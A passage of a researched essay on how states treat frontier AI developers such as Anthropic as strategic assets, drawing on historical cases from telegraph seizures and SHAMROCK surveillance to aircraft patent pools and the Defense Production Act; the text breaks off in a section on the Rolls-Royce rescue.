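# Frontier AI Developers as Strategic Assets: How State Interest Changes What Companies Can Refuse

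## When a company counts as a strategic asset

Frontier AI developers are the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments have begun to treat them as strategic assets, meaning things a state thinks too important to its security or power to leave to the market alone. According to the trade magazine Security Management, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling production for national defence, to make the American developer Anthropic remove safeguards from its Claude models. At the same time, he threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, which allows the government to exclude it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called these threats "inherently contradictory" in a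 company statement, since one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that the company endangered it.

How far they really conflict depends on what makes an asset strategic in the first place.

### Importance, externality, nationalization

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, start from a complaint. People use the word "strategic" loosely, often to win support for an agenda they already have. Their own test asks whether an asset needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because neither the market nor any single security agency would handle it well if left to itself. They write this as a product:

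strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's economic and military value. An externality is an effect on people outside the transaction that produces it. The externality factor measures how much firms or agencies pursuing their own interests will undersupply something the country needs or fail to guard against a harm. Nationalization measures how much the outside effects fall on the home country rather than on the whole world, so that a gain for one state tends to be a loss for its rival. The term does not refer to state ownership in this formula.

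Ding and Dafoe multiply the factors because an asset that lacks any one of them is not strategic, however high it scores on the others. With invented scores between 0 and 1, for example, a new malaria vaccine might get 0.9 for importance, 0.9 for externality and only 0.1 for nationalization, since everyone benefits and no rival loses. Its product is 0.081, lower than the 0.125 of an asset that scores 0.5 on each factor. Adding the scores would instead rank the vaccine higher, at 1.9 against 1.5. The factors have no real units, and two analysts could score the same asset very differently, so the formula is best used as a checklist on which every item is required.

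Ding and Dafoe then describe three ways that private decisions can fail the nation. Under the cumulative logic, an asset depends on skill and capital that take years to build up, and whoever is ahead tends to stay ahead. A firm that looks only at its own returns may never start making jet engines, for example, and a country that has lost the skill cannot quickly regain it. The infrastructure logic covers technologies such as railways and electricity, which raise the performance of the whole economy and the armed forces while the builder collects only part of the gain. The dependency logic covers supplies that somebody else can cut off and that cannot be replaced quickly. Each buyer of imported oil, for example, picks a cheap supplier and ignores the added risk to the country.

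According to Ding and Dafoe, all three apply to AI. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) returns to the oil comparison, arguing that oil is a better analogy for AI and advanced chips than nuclear technology, partly because private companies dominate both industries. Nuclear weapons programmes developed inside governments, whereas governments had to learn how to steer oil companies that they mostly did not own.

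### From the technology to the company

A firm that sells payroll software to mid-sized businesses has little strategic value compared with a frontier AI developer. It has some importance, because a month of unpaid wages would hurt, but almost no military value. Its customers pay for most of the benefit they get. If it closed, they would move to a competitor, and no foreign power would become stronger or weaker.

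The AI developer scores high on importance because its models write software, help with military planning and find flaws in other people's code. The externality is also large, because a model that finds flaws at scale can protect or endanger millions of people who never bought anything from the developer. If a foreign intelligence service steals the model, the developer bears only part of the loss, so it will probably spend less on security than its government would like. Nationalization is the factor the company can change most through its own choices. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the home state and its allies can have first use of it. Once the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, anyone can run a copy, including rival armies, and much of the national advantage disappears. A government may therefore care a great deal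 about a release decision (whether, when and to whom a company makes a model or finding available) without wanting to run the company.

Ding and Dafoe were writing about resources and technologies, however, and a technology can be strategic even if no single company is. If five domestic developers offer similar capabilities, the government can reject one firm's terms and buy from another. A company is itself strategic when the state cannot get the capability elsewhere in time. The dependency logic, which is easily associated with foreign suppliers, then applies to a domestic one.

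The two threats of February 2026 imply conflicting descriptions of Anthropic, but both make sense as responses to dependence. A buyer that relies on a supplier and dislikes its terms can either take control of the supply or stop relying on it.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) recommends that governments instead use open-weight models, which they can copy onto their own machines and run under their own rules, and which no vendor can then withdraw. It also argues that these models have caught up with the frontier, leaving developers with nothing scarce to sell. Its evidence is mostly about cost. In 2024 Amodei expected training runs of $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026, whereas DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, had a reported training cost of under $6 million. In December 2026, however, the best open-weight models are some months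 behind the best closed ones. They are also Chinese, which makes them an uncomfortable foundation for American defence systems. But a lead of some months is small, and where last year's capability is good enough for the job, Grogan's remedy works and the developer has less leverage over the state.

### How interests shift as a technology matures

The formula describes a single point in time. In her 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, Jade Leung tries to explain how the relationship changes over decades. She studies what she calls strategic general purpose technologies, which have great economic value, a substantial effect on national security and uses across many sectors. From seven candidates she chose aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography, all in the United States. She excluded nuclear technology because she rated its generality as low.

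In Leung's model, such a technology passes through three phases. During "emergence and promise", the state pays for research in universities and government laboratories because private investors find it too uncertain. During "commercialisation and proliferation", private money arrives, firms take over the most advanced work, and the armed forces start to want their products. During "consolidation and contestation", a few firms dominate and the state becomes more willing to legislate, typically after an accident or a notorious misuse. Leung assumes that goals stay fixed throughout. The state wants growth, military strength and protection from misuse, firms want profit, and researchers want to pursue research. However, money and the capacity to innovate move to the firms, and the state makes more use of the power to make law, which only it has. The state therefore comes to need the firms more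 while also restraining them more.

Leung's cases fit that central pattern. In all three, the government came to depend on commercial technology and tried harder over time to stop firms from spreading it abroad, usually through export controls. The evidence for other parts of her account was weaker. She expected firms to face a public backlash for selling to the state, but found it only in cryptography, mainly against well-known companies. Less visible suppliers cooperated quietly. She also says legislation tightened consistently across the cases, but her own summary marks it as flat for aerospace, where aviation law already covered much of what new legislation would have addressed.

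Aerospace departed furthest from the model because its firms depend on government contracts, and a company finds it harder to refuse a state that is its essential customer. AI developers look closer to the cryptography companies. The Pentagon's designation letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) then wrote that the letter left the vast majority of customers unaffected, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department. This was the reading of a company about to go to court over the letter. If it is roughly right, Anthropic could lose the Pentagon's business and carry on, which a traditional defence contractor could not.

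Leung tested her model on only three cases, all from one country. She acknowledges that she built it from earlier scholarship and "general intuition" and then refined it on those same cases. A bigger problem is that the model assumes firms seek profit, so they refuse the state when public anger would cost them more than the contract is worth. A company that loses money by refusing a use its leaders think is unsafe or wrong has no obvious place among the model's goals. Leung did predict in 2019 that the AI industry would divide into firms that decline to work with the state on ethical grounds and firms that have no qualms about it. She also predicted that AI companies would face tighter legal limits and more pressure to serve national defence, that the state would use export controls, and that researchers would lose influence, even though employee protests then seemed to be giving them more.

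### Corporate autonomy and where policies sit

Corporate autonomy here means a company's ability to set and keep a policy that its government opposes, and to survive the consequences. Observing it requires a real conflict, in which the government wants a stated policy changed and has some means of applying pressure. The company has shown autonomy if it is still in business afterwards and the policy is still in force. Wealth, access to ministers and a long history of good relations are poor evidence of autonomy. Good relations may only mean that the company never wanted anything its government disliked. Some companies drop a policy, or never adopt one, because they expect trouble. These cases leave no dispute to study, so a record of public fights will tend to make companies look more independent than they are.

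Government pressure can lead a company to permit more or publish less than it wants to. The steps a government must take to get what it wants depend on where the company keeps the relevant policy.

Contract terms are the easiest for a state to change, because the two sides can rewrite them quickly if they agree. A use limit is a term or policy that bars customers, including governments, from certain uses of a product. The Pentagon countered such limits with an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a product for any purpose the law permits.

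Developers enforce other policies by training the model to decline certain requests. Rewording a contract does not change how the model behaves. Retraining the model or supplying a different version takes the company's own engineers and computers, so these policies are harder to remove against the company's will.

In a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a developer commits to tests and protections once its models reach stated levels of danger. Unless a law adopts them, these frameworks are voluntary and the company can rewrite them, so they protect a policy mostly because backing away from it publicly would embarrass the company.

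Release decisions often follow from such frameworks, and they can lead the state to get involved. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its skill at finding software flaws, The Cairo Review's 2026 essay *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argued that a lab which does this "has already conceded the central premise behind state control". If some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch, officials will ask why a company should choose who gets them. That is a fair account of why governments take an interest, but the same premise supports outside testing or licensing just as well as state control.

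Finally, the company charter fixes the firm's legal purpose and can determine who picks its directors. It may entitle directors to turn down profitable work for the sake of a public benefit. This protects them against their shareholders more than against the state, which can pressure the company through its contracts without changing the charter.

### Recognizing strategic treatment

Owning a company, regulating it and treating it as strategic are different things. A state owns a company when it holds all the shares, or enough of them to control it. It regulates when it sets rules for every company of a certain type, which companies can plan around. It treats a company as strategic when officials single out that company, or a very small group, because of what only they can supply, and then use whatever tools are available. A state lottery is government-owned and restaurants are regulated,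 but neither is strategic. The legal forms still overlap. Export control is a form of regulation, but the US Commerce Department can send an is-informed letter that immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company, without public rulemaking.

A quasi-strategic asset is a private company that the state treats as a strategic asset but does not own, and whose legal status is unsettled. An electricity utility knows its duties and what it receives in return, but a quasi-strategic asset may have to refuse a state request to find out.

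Governments rarely announce that they have put a company in this position, so the evidence has to come from conduct. Five signs are worth looking for:

1. **The state secures its own supply.** It places priority orders, asks for early access or sets up special purchasing channels, as the US government did for commercial encryption products in the 1980s.
2. **It denies supply to foreigners.** Export controls are the usual tool. They can reach inside the country through the idea of a deemed export, the release of controlled technology to a foreign person at home, which the law treats as an export.
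3. **It penalizes refusal.** Losing the contract in dispute is ordinary commerce. A penalty that goes beyond that contract, such as a supply chain risk designation, is the sign.
4. **It shields the firm from failure or competition**, with loans, guaranteed orders or tolerance of a monopoly. Leung doubts that the American aerospace industry could sustain itself without the government as early investor and customer.
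5. **It controls what the firm may publish.** This can take the form of prior review, in which officials examine research or a product before its release. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, sought such review of academic cryptography.

Any one of these signs alone proves little, since armies also secure their supply of ordinary goods such as boots. The signs are stronger evidence when officials target a named company, and stronger still when several appear together. Penalties for refusal are the hardest to interpret, because officials also punish companies out of irritation or to warn others, and a government that cannot do without a supplier has good reason not to exclude it. Useful evidence includes whether the government is looking for a replacement at the same time and how long it keeps using the product after the penalty takes effect.

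## Telephone, telegraph and radio companies, 1914 to 1984

The US government ran the country's telephone and telegraph companies for one year from 31 July 1918. AT&T, the parent of the Bell telephone system, had argued since 1913 that telephones should stay in private hands, as a regulated monopoly. Albert Burleson, the Postmaster General, wanted the Post Office to run them, as in Britain, and had begun studying how to acquire them in 1913. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) describes how he used the opportunity the war gave him.

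### The takeover of the wires

The legal basis was a joint resolution of Congress, which President Woodrow Wilson signed on 16 July 1918. It let him take control of the telephone and telegraph networks whenever he thought this necessary for national security or defence, until a peace treaty was ratified. Burleson had warned of spies and of a paralysed network. Supporters admitted that no emergency yet existed, and Wilson promised to use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He proclaimed the takeover six days after signing the resolution.

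AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, thought he had no bargaining power. On the way to meet Burleson, he told two colleagues that the government could do as it pleased with the company. When the talk turned to compensation, he said, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied."

The terms were generous. The contract of October 1918 kept AT&T's dividend at $8 a share and preserved the 4.5% fee that local Bell companies paid to the system's long-distance arm. The government paid the taxes, allowed 5.72% a year for depreciation and agreed to cover any injuries or expenses. In effect, it guaranteed AT&T's old rate of return and took all the risk. Burleson probably had little choice, since the Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network. He kept the companies' staff in their posts, and from January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives managed operations.

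Burleson also raised prices. In August 1918 he authorized installation charges of $5 to $15, which AT&T had long wanted, though he cut them to $3.50 after the armistice. Long-distance rates rose by 20% in January 1919, and local rates followed in March. Janson and Yoo put the combined increases at about $50 million. State regulators won injunctions in ten states against $16 million of the increases, which held until the Supreme Court ruled 8 to 1 in June that the war power extended even to calls within a single state. The network still lost money, and under the contract the government owed AT&T $13 million. The company waived $4 million of that to get a quick settlement.

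AT&T benefited more lastingly from Burleson's dislike of competition. In 1913, to end an antitrust dispute, it had promised to stop buying its direct competitors, a pledge known as the Kingsbury Commitment. Burleson thought rival telephone systems were wasteful, so he told companies to press ahead with mergers and approved 34 of them. Shelter from competition is one of the five signs of strategic treatment, and Janson and Yoo argue that it helped AT&T recover its monopoly.

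Wilson added undersea cables to the takeover on 2 November 1918, nine days before the armistice. Burleson wanted the Commercial Cable Company and its chief rival, Western Union, to run their Atlantic cables as one system. When Clarence Mackay, Commercial Cable's president, refused, Burleson put Western Union's president in charge of the cables. Commercial Cable kept resisting, and in March 1919 Burleson stripped its officers, directors and owners of any supervisory role.

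Burleson hoped to keep the wires permanently. *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, an official's letter to Wilson's government, described the expense of buying them as the main obstacle in the public's mind and put the physical value of the Bell System alone at about $1.2 billion. By the spring of 1919, Burleson had lost most of his allies. Higher rates had angered customers and state regulators, a telephone strike had spread through parts of New England, and the fighting was over. In May, Vail and the head of the independent telephone companies' association asked Congress for their property back.

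On 11 July, Wilson approved a law returning the telephones, telegraphs and cables to their owners, according to *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963), and government control ended at midnight on 31 July. AT&T had therefore kept its ownership and its dividend without openly defying the government. Mackay, who had defied it, lost control of his company for only a few months.

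### The Navy and the founding of RCA

Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted the government to own radio, much as Burleson wanted it to own the telephones, but he could not get the plan through Congress. In 1919 the Navy got part of what it wanted through a private company instead.

General Electric had developed the Alexanderson alternator, a machine that generated radio waves powerful enough for reliable transmission across oceans. British Marconi wanted exclusive use of the machine and offered about $3 million for 24 complete transmitters, later adding $1 million towards development costs. General Electric had spent more than $1 million on the alternator and wanted to recover the money. The US Navy feared that a sale would give Britain, which already dominated the world's undersea cables, control of long-distance radio too.

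On 7 and 8 April, two naval officers, Rear Admiral Bullard and Stanford Hooper, met General Electric's leaders in New York. The officers brought no legal order. Bullard argued that the sale would hand Britain a monopoly, and told Owen Young, one of the directors, that President Wilson was interested in the matter. The directors answered that they had a duty to their stockholders and that no American company was able to buy the machine. After further appeals to their patriotism, they voted to end the talks with Marconi. According to a participant's account in the magazine Radio Broadcast, Young also concluded that continuing would be unpatriotic. Wilson's part is harder to establish. Nobody looked into it until 1929, when he and Bullard were both dead, and accounts differ on when Bullard mentioned the President.

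General Electric had given up its customer before receiving any promise in return. Young soon came to Washington to ask what he should do with the alternator, and the officers suggested that the company set up its own international radio service. Together they drafted an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to grant the new company a monopoly of low-frequency radio. Daniels saw value in the agreement but would not sign it before consulting colleagues in the Cabinet and Congress. General Electric decided to go ahead without the government's approval.

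To do so it needed American Marconi, the British company's affiliate in the United States. Around the start of the war, Hooper had told American Marconi's general manager that the company got few government orders because the Navy disliked things about it, and had advised him to transfer the stock to American owners. In September 1919 British Marconi sold its 364,826 shares in American Marconi to General Electric, partly because British Marconi's directors believed Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations in the United States.

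The Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was formed on 17 October 1919. Its articles of incorporation allowed only US citizens to serve as directors or officers and barred foreigners from holding and voting more than 20% of the stock. They also let the government take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors thought advisable. The board then invited Wilson to nominate a naval officer to present the government's views on radio at its meetings. Wilson approved Bullard in January 1920, and by Howeth's count, Bullard attended 29 of 32 meetings. This arrangement let the government learn about RCA's plans and object to them, on terms that RCA's own directors had set.

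The Navy prevailed on foreign control, the issue it cared about most. General Electric lost a sale but received 2 million common shares in a company with a virtual US monopoly of long-distance radio between fixed points. Because this alternative paid so well, it is hard to know how long patriotism alone would have kept General Electric from selling the alternator.

### Why the telegrams kept coming

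During the Second World War, censorship law gave the military access to all international telegrams. The Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' messages in peacetime, so in August 1945 it asked RCA, ITT and Western Union, which carried most of that traffic, to continue providing access in secret. The resulting operation, codenamed SHAMROCK, lasted until 1975. The fullest account is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a 1976 report by the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies.

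The Army's representatives went first to ITT, where an official "very definitely and finally refused". They then went to Western Union, which agreed to take part unless the Attorney General ruled the programme illegal. On 21 August, three days after the Army had sent them to New York, they returned to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company holding out. ITT's president then reversed the refusal, on condition that the Attorney General found the programme lawful. RCA's president was also willing, but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

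The executives' lawyers uniformly advised against taking part, and the Communications Act of 1934 barred anyone who handled a telegram from divulging its contents. The executives also feared that the communications workers' union would expose them. So they asked the Attorney General, Tom Clark, to assure them personally that he would protect them from lawsuits, and they asked for immediate efforts to make the interception legal. Deliveries had begun by early October. The committee inferred from this that Clark had given this assurance, but the documents it later obtained did not show that he had.

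In 1947 the companies asked again, and this time they wanted the President's word as well. James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, said he was speaking for President Truman when he told ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution. He warned them that he could not bind his successors. The following June his office tried to have Congress relax the 1934 Act. A Senate committee approved the amendment, though not unanimously, and the Defense Department then let it drop to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. Forrestal's successor renewed the assurances in 1949, and the Church Committee found no evidence that the companies ever asked for them again. (Congress did later grant telephone companies legal immunity for helping with surveillance after 2001.)

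The National Security Agency (NSA) inherited the SHAMROCK programme in 1952. RCA and ITT handed over virtually all their international traffic, while Western Union supplied only certain foreign messages. In the early years, Army staff in an office on RCA's New York premises sorted the company's paper tapes by hand to find foreign traffic. RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and by the next year the NSA could search them electronically. This let the agency pick out telegrams of Americans on its watch lists, which came to include antiwar and civil rights activists. NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in SHAMROCK's last two or three years, but no total exists for the whole period.

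The companies said they had acted out of patriotism, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that fear of punishment kept them in the programme for thirty years. Money does not explain their participation either, as both the companies and the NSA denied any payment or favouritism. The companies had received only a promise of protection, which became less reliable with every change of administration.

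A better explanation is that nobody senior had to make the decision again. A few mid-level managers looked after the arrangement and assumed it had been valid when their predecessors made it. No company witness could remember executives ever reviewing it. The companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents, according to testimony summarized at a hearing of the Church Committee (1975), so a new executive would have found nothing in the files. No one at the companies asked what the NSA did with the telegrams, and the NSA did not tell them it was reading Americans' messages. RCA and ITT staff in Washington believed their copies were going to the FBI.

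Western Union International, a separate firm by 1968, did stop participating. In February of that year one of its vice presidents discovered an NSA microfilm machine in the transmission room. The company's president wanted to know whose machine it was and on what basis it was there. The NSA courier replied that he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis. Copying continued until 1972, when company officials "discovered" it again and halted it. The committee mentions no penalty, and the company could apparently leave with little consequence once somebody with authority knew about the arrangement.

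RCA and ITT were still supplying telegrams when Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA's stated reasons were that the programme no longer produced valuable intelligence and that the risk of exposure had grown.

### AT&T's two antitrust cases

In 1949 the government tried to break up AT&T while asking it to take on some of the country's most sensitive military work. The Justice Department sued to make AT&T give up Western Electric, its equipment manufacturer. That May, President Truman wrote to AT&T's president supporting a request for Bell Laboratories, the company's research arm, to direct Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico.

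AT&T made use of the contradiction by winning the support of the Defense Department, whose officials lobbied the Justice Department's antitrust chief to dismiss the case, according to History of Computer Communications, an online history. AT&T was by then building missiles and managing Sandia, and would soon receive a major contract for SAGE, a computerized air-defence system. The parties settled in 1956 through a consent decree, an agreement that a court makes binding. The decree required no divestiture, according to the history site Bunk. AT&T had to offer its patents to others without discrimination, the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported.

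The Defense Department's lobbying probably strengthened AT&T in a negotiation that was already going the company's way, rather than deciding whether it kept Western Electric. According to the online history, Justice officials had already signalled that they might drop the demand for divestiture in return for a face-saving concession. The Defense Department also failed to get the dismissal it asked for.

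The Justice Department sued again in 1974. *Supplemented Statement of Mark Rosenblum* describes both suits as resting on the view that the Bell System's integrated structure was inherently anticompetitive. The Defense Department again tried to stop the case. Caspar Weinberger, then Secretary of Defense, told senators in 1981 that AT&T's network was the most important one serving the country's strategic systems, and that he had urged the Attorney General to drop the suit. William Baxter, who ran antitrust enforcement, continued the case, and President Reagan sided with him. The court entered the decree in August 1982, and the break-up took effect in 1984.

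The argument's failure this time fits a pattern that O'Keefe describes in *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?*, which examines eleven American episodes in which security affected antitrust enforcement. Economic and security considerations conflicted in seven of them. Security generally prevailed in all four that date from 1940 to 1972. During the Second World War, for example, Roosevelt suspended most antitrust matters, around 25 by one lawyer's recollection, after complaints that they were disrupting war production. Economics prevailed in two of the three later conflicts, including AT&T's. O'Keefe attributes the change partly to the Chicago school of economics, which from the late 1970s persuaded officials and judges to assess antitrust cases by their effect on efficiency. He also suggests that the end of the Cold War may have played a role, but that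 cannot explain a decision Reagan made in the early 1980s.

The three later cases are weak evidence of a trend, and one of them fits awkwardly. In 2015 the Pentagon wanted its own power to block mergers among defence companies, so security officials were asking for tougher treatment of their suppliers. AT&T is therefore the only case since 1972 in which economic considerations outweighed an attempt to shield a company. In the third case, Reagan himself halted an investigation of transatlantic airlines in 1984 after British protests. O'Keefe does not include the 1956 settlement, which would somewhat strengthen the evidence for the older pattern.

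Presidents intervened in five of the seven conflicts, and their involvement may matter more than the economic theory. If Weinberger was right, AT&T was at least as important to the armed forces in 1981 as in 1956. But its protection depended on the Defense Department winning an argument inside the government, and a president could decide that the country needed the network but did not need one company to own all of it.

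O'Keefe found only one case in which the government treated a company more harshly for unrelated security reasons. In 1954, after a US-backed coup in Guatemala, it revived a suit against the United Fruit Company to appear less beholden to the company. Leniency has been much more common, and it continued after AT&T. In 2019 a federal appeals court cited the Defense and Energy Departments' national security concerns when it suspended an antitrust order against the chip company Qualcomm.

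## Aircraft and space companies, 1917 to 2023

American aircraft makers in 1917 sold mostly to the Army and Navy. They had very few customers outside the government, whereas AT&T had millions. Economists call a market with one buyer a monopsony. A seller in such a market can lose much of its freedom without ever being commanded to do anything, because it has no one else to sell to if the buyer dislikes its terms.

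### One buyer for aircraft

The Wright-Martin Company owned the Wright brothers' 1906 patent on keeping an aeroplane level in flight. Early in 1917 it was demanding $1,000 for each aircraft other manufacturers built. The armed forces wanted aircraft quickly and cheaply, but Bittlingmayer (1988), in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*, reports that some firms hesitated to take military contracts for fear of being sued. That spring a government advisory committee proposed a pool in which manufacturers would share their patents. Wright-Martin held out for large royalties until Congress passed a law allowing the government to take the patents in return for compensation.

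Under the agreement, members paid $200 for each aircraft they built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this, its rival Curtiss $40 and the manufacturers' association $25. Newspapers attacked even these payments as the work of an "aircraft trust", the Navy Secretary again raised the possibility of condemnation, and the pool halved its royalties. The government also offered rewards. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, Wright-Martin and Curtiss won multi-million-dollar contracts as soon as they agreed to join.

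Historians dispute whether patents were holding up production. Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, argue that officials invented the problem to get technology cheaply from firms that had no other large customer. In a 2014 summary for Oxford University Press's blog, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth*, they put the Wright royalty under the pool at 1%, in a year when Congress thought 5% fair for an enemy-owned patent. Matt Levy, a patent lawyer who worked for a computer industry association, replies that the patent war was real and cites a 1914 newspaper report that aviation had gone dormant. Either way, the threat of condemnation probably explains the low price, as Bittlingmayer also concludes.

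Aircraft makers had little more control over their designs. In 1921, for example, the Army gave Boeing an order for 200 fighters that Thomas-Morse had designed. When the government ordered one firm's design from another, the pool at first gave the designer 1% of the purchase price, up to $50,000 a model, but the members later dropped this rule. *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) reports that the law offered little protection for airframe designs until Congress strengthened it in 1926.

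By 1940 the government wanted far more aircraft factories than the industry wanted to build. *Expansion of Aircraft Production*, in The Army Air Forces in World War II, describes how manufacturers still made aircraft largely by hand. Many industrialists also expected the Depression to return after the war. According to EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*, Washington offered them cheap loans, permission to write off new defence plants at 20% a year instead of 5%, and "cost-plus" contracts, which covered a firm's costs and added a profit. The government also built factories itself and leased them to manufacturers. Companies that accepted these terms took little financial risk, but their main customer often owned their factories too. Some of these arrangements have lasted, and Lockheed Martin still assembles the F-35 fighter in a government-owned plant in Fort Worth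 that dates from the war.

When the Cold War ended, the Pentagon had less money to spend. At a dinner in 1993, Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry told industry executives there would not be enough work for all of them and that the Pentagon would let some companies disappear. He did not order any mergers, but that year the department agreed to pay part of the restructuring costs of contractors that combined, if the merger would save the department money. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and Boeing absorbed McDonnell Douglas in 1997.

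The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) says that the number of aerospace and defence prime contractors, the firms that contract directly with the government for whole systems, fell from 51 to 5 in the 1990s. It takes that figure from a commission of 2002. Its own counts by type of weapon show how early most of the decline came:

| Category | US suppliers in 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
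|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |

The counts start three years before the dinner, so Perry's warning cannot explain all of the fall. The Department of Defense points to shrinking budgets and to long gaps between new programmes, which make it hard for a losing bidder to keep its engineers until the next competition. The launch figures leave out SpaceX, whose partly reusable rockets were carrying military satellites by 2020.

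With fewer suppliers, the Pentagon became more dependent on each of them. The report criticizes contractors for using their control of technical data to lock the department in, so the remaining companies can bargain hard over prices and intellectual property. They have much less leverage if they object to a weapon's purpose, because the Pentagon is often the only customer and selling the weapon abroad requires the government's permission. The government could also halt the mergers it had encouraged. In 1998 it sued to stop Lockheed Martin from buying Northrop Grumman, and the companies abandoned the deal.

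### What the government may order

Dependence usually makes orders unnecessary, but the US government can also legally compel production. Workers at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, went on strike on 5 June 1941. President Roosevelt threatened the next day to take over the plant, according to the LA Daily Mirror's *North American Aviation Strike* (2011), and he did so on 9 June through *Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941). The Secretary of War soon announced that the strike was broken, and Attorney General Robert Jackson said it had looked more like an insurrection, according to *Army Takes Over Plant*, a press report in the Papers Past archive. A second order, *North American Aviation, Inc. Executive order* (1941), told the Army to give up the plant on 2 July.

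North American's management had not defied anyone, but seizure could be used against owners as well as strikers. In October 1941, *Executive Order 8928* (Roosevelt, 1941) directed the Army to seize the plants of Air Associates, using troops if necessary. The company, an aircraft parts maker in New Jersey, had resisted a federal mediation board's terms for taking back strikers. In 1943, *Executive Order 9400* (Roosevelt, 1943) took over a Los Angeles shipyard because the company was performing its Navy contracts badly.

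Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The Act originally let the President requisition property, set wages and prices, and force settlements in some labour disputes (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023), but Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. Title I, which is still in force, contains the two powers that matter most to a reluctant supplier.

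The first is the priority order. The government attaches a rating to a contract, and the company must accept the order and fill it before any unrated ones. Orders rated "DX" also come before those rated "DO". A metalworks with one free press, for example, must make parts for a DO-rated fighter before parts for an airline, and must set both jobs aside if a DX-rated missile needs the press. The government can also give priority to a contract between two private companies, such as a prime contractor and its subcontractor. The Pentagon rates nearly every eligible contract, so most suppliers know the Act as routine paperwork.

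The second power, allocation, lets the President control how materials, services or facilities are distributed across the economy. No president has taken a new allocation action since the Cold War, though the power supports a standing scheme under which airlines make aircraft available for military emergencies. In return, the Pentagon gives them preference when it hires carriers for its peacetime passengers and cargo.

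Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully disobeys Title I faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large company, but the prison term matters to its executives, and the government can also ask a court for an injunction. Under the Code, a company that obeys owes no damages for the consequences of complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid, so an airline whose parts arrive late because of a DX order cannot recover its losses from the metalworks.

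The Act leaves a supplier some room to object. It forbids the supplier to impose different terms on a rated order than on comparable orders, which suggests that a supplier might be able to keep a condition it applies to every customer. The regulations also allow a company to reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless the responsible department directs otherwise. Under Title I, nobody has to help with chemical or biological weapons unless the President or a cabinet-level delegate authorizes it. Title I makes no such exception for other weapons, including nuclear ones, or for a company's moral objections in general.

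These rules fit disputes over who gets a product first, but they apply less easily when the government wants a different product, as it did when Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards from Claude.

Most of the Act is also temporary. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gives the next expiry date as 30 September 2026. It also describes a House bill that would extend the Act for five years but limit priority orders to declared emergencies and disasters. A committee approved the bill 41 to 0. Three weeks after the expiry date, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money under the Act was still going to energy companies.

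The Supreme Court set the main limit on seizure in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer. In April 1952, with a strike about to stop steel production during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Defense Production Act's requisition power was still in force, but the government's lawyers called it too cumbersome for the crisis. The companies sued, and in June the Court ruled 6 to 3 that the seizure was unlawful because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it.

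Robert Jackson, by then a justice, voted against Truman and explained why North American had been different. He wrote that Congress had authorized the seizure of plants that refused government orders, and that the company's owners had all but consented. North American was also under binding contracts to supply the government, and its plant contained government-owned machinery. These last two points apply to almost any firm that depends on military orders. Youngstown therefore protects a steelmaker with many customers more than an aircraft maker with one. The ruling also restrained a president who acted without Congress, which remains free to authorize seizures. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets a president take possession of a plant that refuses certain orders for the armed forces.

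### Rescue and the golden share

A state that cannot do without a firm may also refuse to let it fail. Rolls-Royce had agreed to supply engines for Lockheed's TriStar airliner at a fixed price, and the cost of developing them bankrupted it in February 1971. Edward Heath's government had come to office promising not to rescue failing companies, but within weeks of the bankruptcy it nationalized the parts of Rolls-Royce that made engines for the Royal Air Force and many other customers.

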